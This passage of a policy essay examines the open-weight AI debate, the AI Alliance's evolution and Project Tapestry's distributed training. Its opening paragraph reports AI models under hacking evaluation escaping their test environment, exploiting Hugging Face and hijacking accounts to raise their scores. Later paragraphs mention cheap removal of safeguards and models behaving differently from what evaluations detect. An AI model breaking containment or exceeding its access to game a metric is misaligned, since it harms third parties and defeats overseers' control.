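Both sides of the dispute can cite a well-known AI security incident from 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts one of the largest collections of AI models and was a founding member of the Alliance. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability while looking for information that would raise their scores, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). OpenAI said no customer data was compromised. Researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

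Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), in its response. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says the model was used in the forensic review, after the company's security team had contained the intrusion. Some other accounts credited the model with helping to contain the attack.

The breach is good evidence that a company can lose control of its models even when it keeps them on its own systems. The investigation is an example of the defensive value of open weights, because a security team can run such a model on its own machines without sending details of an attack to an outside company. But this single example doesn't show that a closed model would have done worse.

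The incident does not show that open release is safe, either. OpenAI was able to pause part of its testing and add safeguards. If a developer had published the weights of models with the same abilities and tendencies, anyone could have run them, and no single company could have stopped all use of them.

### Chinese models in American companies

By August 2026 Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). The two House chairmen, both Republicans, investigated why American companies were using them and published their findings on 20 November. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS,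 2026). Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

This supports the argument from access, though it is weaker evidence of what a poorly funded university department gains from open models. Airbnb and DoorDash chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough, and both companies could presumably have paid for closed ones.

The evidence on power is mixed. Free Chinese models weaken the hold of the leading American companies, but the chairmen fear that American businesses will come to depend on China instead. DoorDash estimated that it might need six months to replace one model built into a larger system. Some new Chinese licenses also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can keep the copy it has, but it may have to accept new terms to get a better one. This is close to what Widder and colleagues warned about.

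The chairmen's security evidence mostly favors the critics of open release. They said removing the safeguards from Zhipu's September model costs a few thousand dollars in compute. They also cited public reports that an attacker had breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October with an AI hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is a more concrete case of harm than the NCSC offered, but it doesn't show whether the attacker would have failed with a closed model. The chairmen also warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If they are right, outside scrutiny is harder than supporters of open weights tend to assume, even with access to the weights.

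Some of their objections are to China rather than to openness. They acknowledged that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also building an American open-weight alternative.

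The chairmen also cited federal findings that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If those findings are correct, keeping weights closed did not prevent the copying, and a ban on American open models would reduce misuse less than it might seem to, because criminals could still download Chinese ones.

The chairmen's proposals are not law, and other groups want Congress to protect open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for American open weights. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Lower costs are a benefit, but they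 don't address the worry about a model as capable as Zhipu's.

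## What the AI Alliance became, 2024 to 2026

The AI Alliance more than tripled its membership in two and a half years. Another 28 organizations joined in February 2024, according to the University at Buffalo's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024). Buffalo was one of them, yet Jinjun Xiong, the director of its AI institute, called it a founding member, so the label is loose. Membership passed 180 by June 2025 and 200 by April 2026. That summer Anthony Annunziata, the IBM director who then chaired the Alliance, counted 205 organizations in 29 countries and more than 100 projects, according to the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to a July briefing, mentions only "more than 30 open projects". The project counts may use different definitions, and neither shows how many members are active.

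Some of the AI Alliance's output is useful and uncontroversial. Docling converts PDFs and other documents into a form that AI programs can use, and SemiKong is a language model for the semiconductor industry. According to the Alliance, IBM Research was the main developer of Docling, and Aitomatic, an industrial AI company, helped lead SemiKong. The Alliance has also promoted GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for AI that works with geographic data, which fits its 2023 promise to build evaluation tools. It's hard to tell how much the coalition added to any of these projects. IBM, for example, could have released Docling alone.

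### A charity and a trade association

In June 2025 the Alliance split into two non-profits. A research and education charity supports scientific and open-source projects, and a technology and advocacy association works on policy and industry standards and promotes open-source AI, according to the AI Alliance (2025). US tax law limits how much a charity can lobby, but not how much a trade association can lobby for its members' common interests. In November 2026 the charity was still waiting for the tax authorities to recognize its exempt status, according to the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page.

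The association takes a clearer side than the coalition did in 2023. It warns that regulation could block open-source models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded", and it plans to spend members' dues on publicity and educating Congress and federal agencies. Companies in the top membership tier get a seat on its policy steering committee, and those in the second tier can vote for the committee, according to the AI Alliance. A university that joins only the charity doesn't pay for this work or get those rights.

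Universities are among the 20 member organizations on the steering committee that oversees project strategy, but they have less of a role on the charity's board. The first board was supposed to include someone from ETH Zurich, the Swiss university, but the Alliance had not named anyone by April 2026, and the seat had disappeared by June. In late November, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed five board members: Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic, Rebecca Weiss of the benchmarking group MLCommons, Greg Lindahl of the web archive Common Crawl, Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery, and Yann LeCun. LeCun is a professor at NYU, but the Alliance lists him as chairman of the startup AMI Labs and as its own chief science advisor.

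Meta no longer appears to co-chair the Alliance. The 2025 announcement gave Meta a founding co-chair on both boards but didn't name a person. In April 2026 the leadership page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's name, and by June the Alliance had removed the company from both boards. Annunziata was the charity's chairman in August but was no longer listed by late November, so neither of the companies that launched the Alliance then had a seat on the charity's board. The Alliance named nobody on the association's board at the time, so the association's leadership is unclear. IBM staff still help to run the programs, and the association still advertises Meta as a member. Meta also signed the July 2026 letter in defense of open-weight AI. It is unclear from the letter and the board changes whether Meta still publishes the weights of its own leading models.

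Cornell's membership in late 2026 is unconfirmed. It has no seat on the charity's board, and the Alliance doesn't name it among the participants in Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared model across several countries. Stony Brook, part of the state university system that shares Empire AI with Cornell, does take part. Most of the Alliance's 200 members are missing from Tapestry too, so Cornell's absence doesn't mean it has left the Alliance, and its researchers could have worked on smaller projects.

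### Project Tapestry

In April 2026 the Alliance launched Tapestry and appointed LeCun, who had left Meta, as chief science advisor. LeCun says of open-weight models, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." Widder and colleagues made much the same complaint about open AI. Tapestry is supposed to fix this by letting institutions train a model together while each keeps control of its own data.

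Each site starts from the same base model and trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. It then sends a coordinator the difference between its new and starting weights. The coordinator combines these differences, updates the base model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats. A site can also train its own version further for a particular language or industry and keep that version for itself.

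This is federated training in the usual sense, and the Alliance used the word "federated" when it launched the project. The project's technical document, Project Tapestry (2026), uses "consortium training" instead, because federated methods were developed around phones and hospitals with little data each, whereas Tapestry is intended for a few dozen large computing centers. The document acknowledges that the two differ in who takes part and how they govern the project, not in the mathematics.

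The promise that data never leaves a site applies only to the data that partners choose to hold back. Partners at the AI Alliance's Paris workshop (2026) discussed several arrangements, from data that anyone may share to data that a site uses only for its private version. Some partners could let the consortium train centrally on data that it may not pass on.

### How to combine the weights

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. It gives each site influence in proportion to the amount of data it used. With two sites, the new value of a weight *w* is

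*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the values that the sites reached and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of examples they trained on.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.0. The first site trains on 300 documents and moves it to 1.4, and the second trains on 100 documents and moves it to 0.6. The combined value is (300 × 1.4 + 100 × 0.6) / 400, or 1.2. The coordinator does the same calculation for every weight in the model.

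Tapestry's design uses a different rule, based on a method called DiLoCo. The coordinator still averages the sites' changes, but it can adjust the average before applying it. In the example, the weighted average change is +0.2, so a coordinator that applies half of each average change would move the weight to 1.1 instead of 1.2. It can also carry over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so that a weight that keeps rising rises faster. If the coordinator applies the full average and carries nothing over, the result is the same as with federated averaging.

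Dean Wampler, one of the project's architects, told the Paris workshop that another reason averaging was not enough is that the project needs people to review each site's contribution and a way to undo a bad one, much as open-source maintainers can reject or reverse a code change.

### The first milestone

The Alliance completed the first trials, which it calls Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. BharatGen, India's publicly funded AI program, and Monash University in Australia took part, as did sites in Sydney and Virginia. In October, India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) announced the Australian researchers' involvement. The four sites exchanged only weights, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page. The Alliance aims to go "from two nodes to many" in the next round, which suggests that no more than two sites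 had trained together at once.

When one site lost its connection, the other kept training on the latest update it had received. Halving the number of merges while holding the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse. The Alliance's summary omits the metric behind that figure, the model sizes, the datasets and the rule for combining weights, so it's hard to know how far the finding would apply to a larger run.

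Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more GPUs and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. Sites that exchange so few updates are mostly training separate models. This matters for Tapestry because it plans to combine rich and poor institutions, and the sites with the least hardware may have the least influence on the shared model. Slowing the fast sites down would avoid that, but it would waste their GPUs.

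The most disappointing result was that extra training on culturally specific text changed models' answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change their behavior in open-ended use. Such a model might agree more strongly on a survey that adults should care for their parents, yet give the same advice as before to someone deciding whether to move abroad. In June the Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. If that progress consisted of survey answers, it was less meaningful than it seemed. The Alliance deserves some credit for publishing the result, since adapting models to local cultures is one of Tapestry's main selling points.

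### Whether Tapestry can reach the frontier

Tapestry's stated goal is a model that performs better than any other. The Alliance argues that people won't adopt locally controlled models that are much worse than the leading companies' systems. This is probably true for many uses, but the goal is very hard to reach.

Communication is the easiest obstacle to overcome. A model with 70 billion weights might take up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a site would need about 19 minutes to send its update and another 19 to receive the new model. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging weights at every step would be impractical, but exchanging them every 1,000 steps would add less than 40 minutes to almost three hours of training. In the first milestone, however, merging less often gave worse results. Sites can also send only the largest changes and save the rest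 for later rounds, and a faster connection would solve much of the problem.

The project's page points to published research in which distributed training matched ordinary training. Milestone Zero adds little to that evidence because the reported comparison was between more and fewer merges, and the summary mentions no identical model trained in one place.

Differences in data are harder to deal with. If the two sites in the earlier example had used equal amounts of data, the average of 1.4 and 0.6 would be 1.0, and the shared model would keep nothing of what either site had learned about that weight. Real models have billions of weights, and the changes rarely cancel out so exactly, but sites that train on very different material can still push weights in opposite directions. Frequent merging helps because the sites' models have less time to diverge. The project also plans to let each site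 keep its own version, so the shared model doesn't have to suit every site.

The Alliance also sees the variety of data as an advantage. Much of the text that companies train on comes from the public web, where English is heavily overrepresented. Pedro Ortiz Suarez of the Common Crawl Foundation reported that a pilot with Masakhane, an African language-research community, had found more than 28 million new pages. Material like this could make a model much better in neglected languages, but there is less reason to expect it to close the gap in programming or mathematics.

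Private information can also leak through the weights, because a model sometimes memorizes passages from its training data. A site that sends its weights may send those passages too. Project Tapestry's technical document argues that the risk is lower than with methods that share an update after every step, because a change accumulated over thousands of steps reveals less about each example. The risk may still be too high for medical records, particularly if the consortium later publishes the shared model.

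Wampler has acknowledged that preventing memorization is one of the hard parts. The project's technical website lists some possible defenses for a provisional working group to study. One is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the model, usually making the model somewhat less accurate. Another is secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see only the sites' combined update. That would protect each site's data, but it conflicts with Wampler's plan to review individual contributions and undo the bad ones.

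Total compute is the biggest obstacle. The Alliance's 2026 campaign has a fundraising target of more than $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing for both non-profits combined. If the chips were H100s, the donated computing would be about 13 times what Empire AI can supply in a year, but the 100,000 H100s that xAI was using in 2024 could supply the same amount in about five weeks.

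Tapestry could save a lot by starting from an existing open-weight model, which one of its working groups is considering. The project would then depend at first on whoever released that model, although Nguyen, its chief architect, wants a design in which participants can't lose access "because somebody changed their business model". To become independent, Tapestry would need large training runs of its own.

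Tapestry's schedule is less ambitious than its slogans suggest. The project planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and begin early deployments in the first half of 2027. It planned the frontier-scale effort for the summer of 2027 or later, and only if it found enough compute, data and money.
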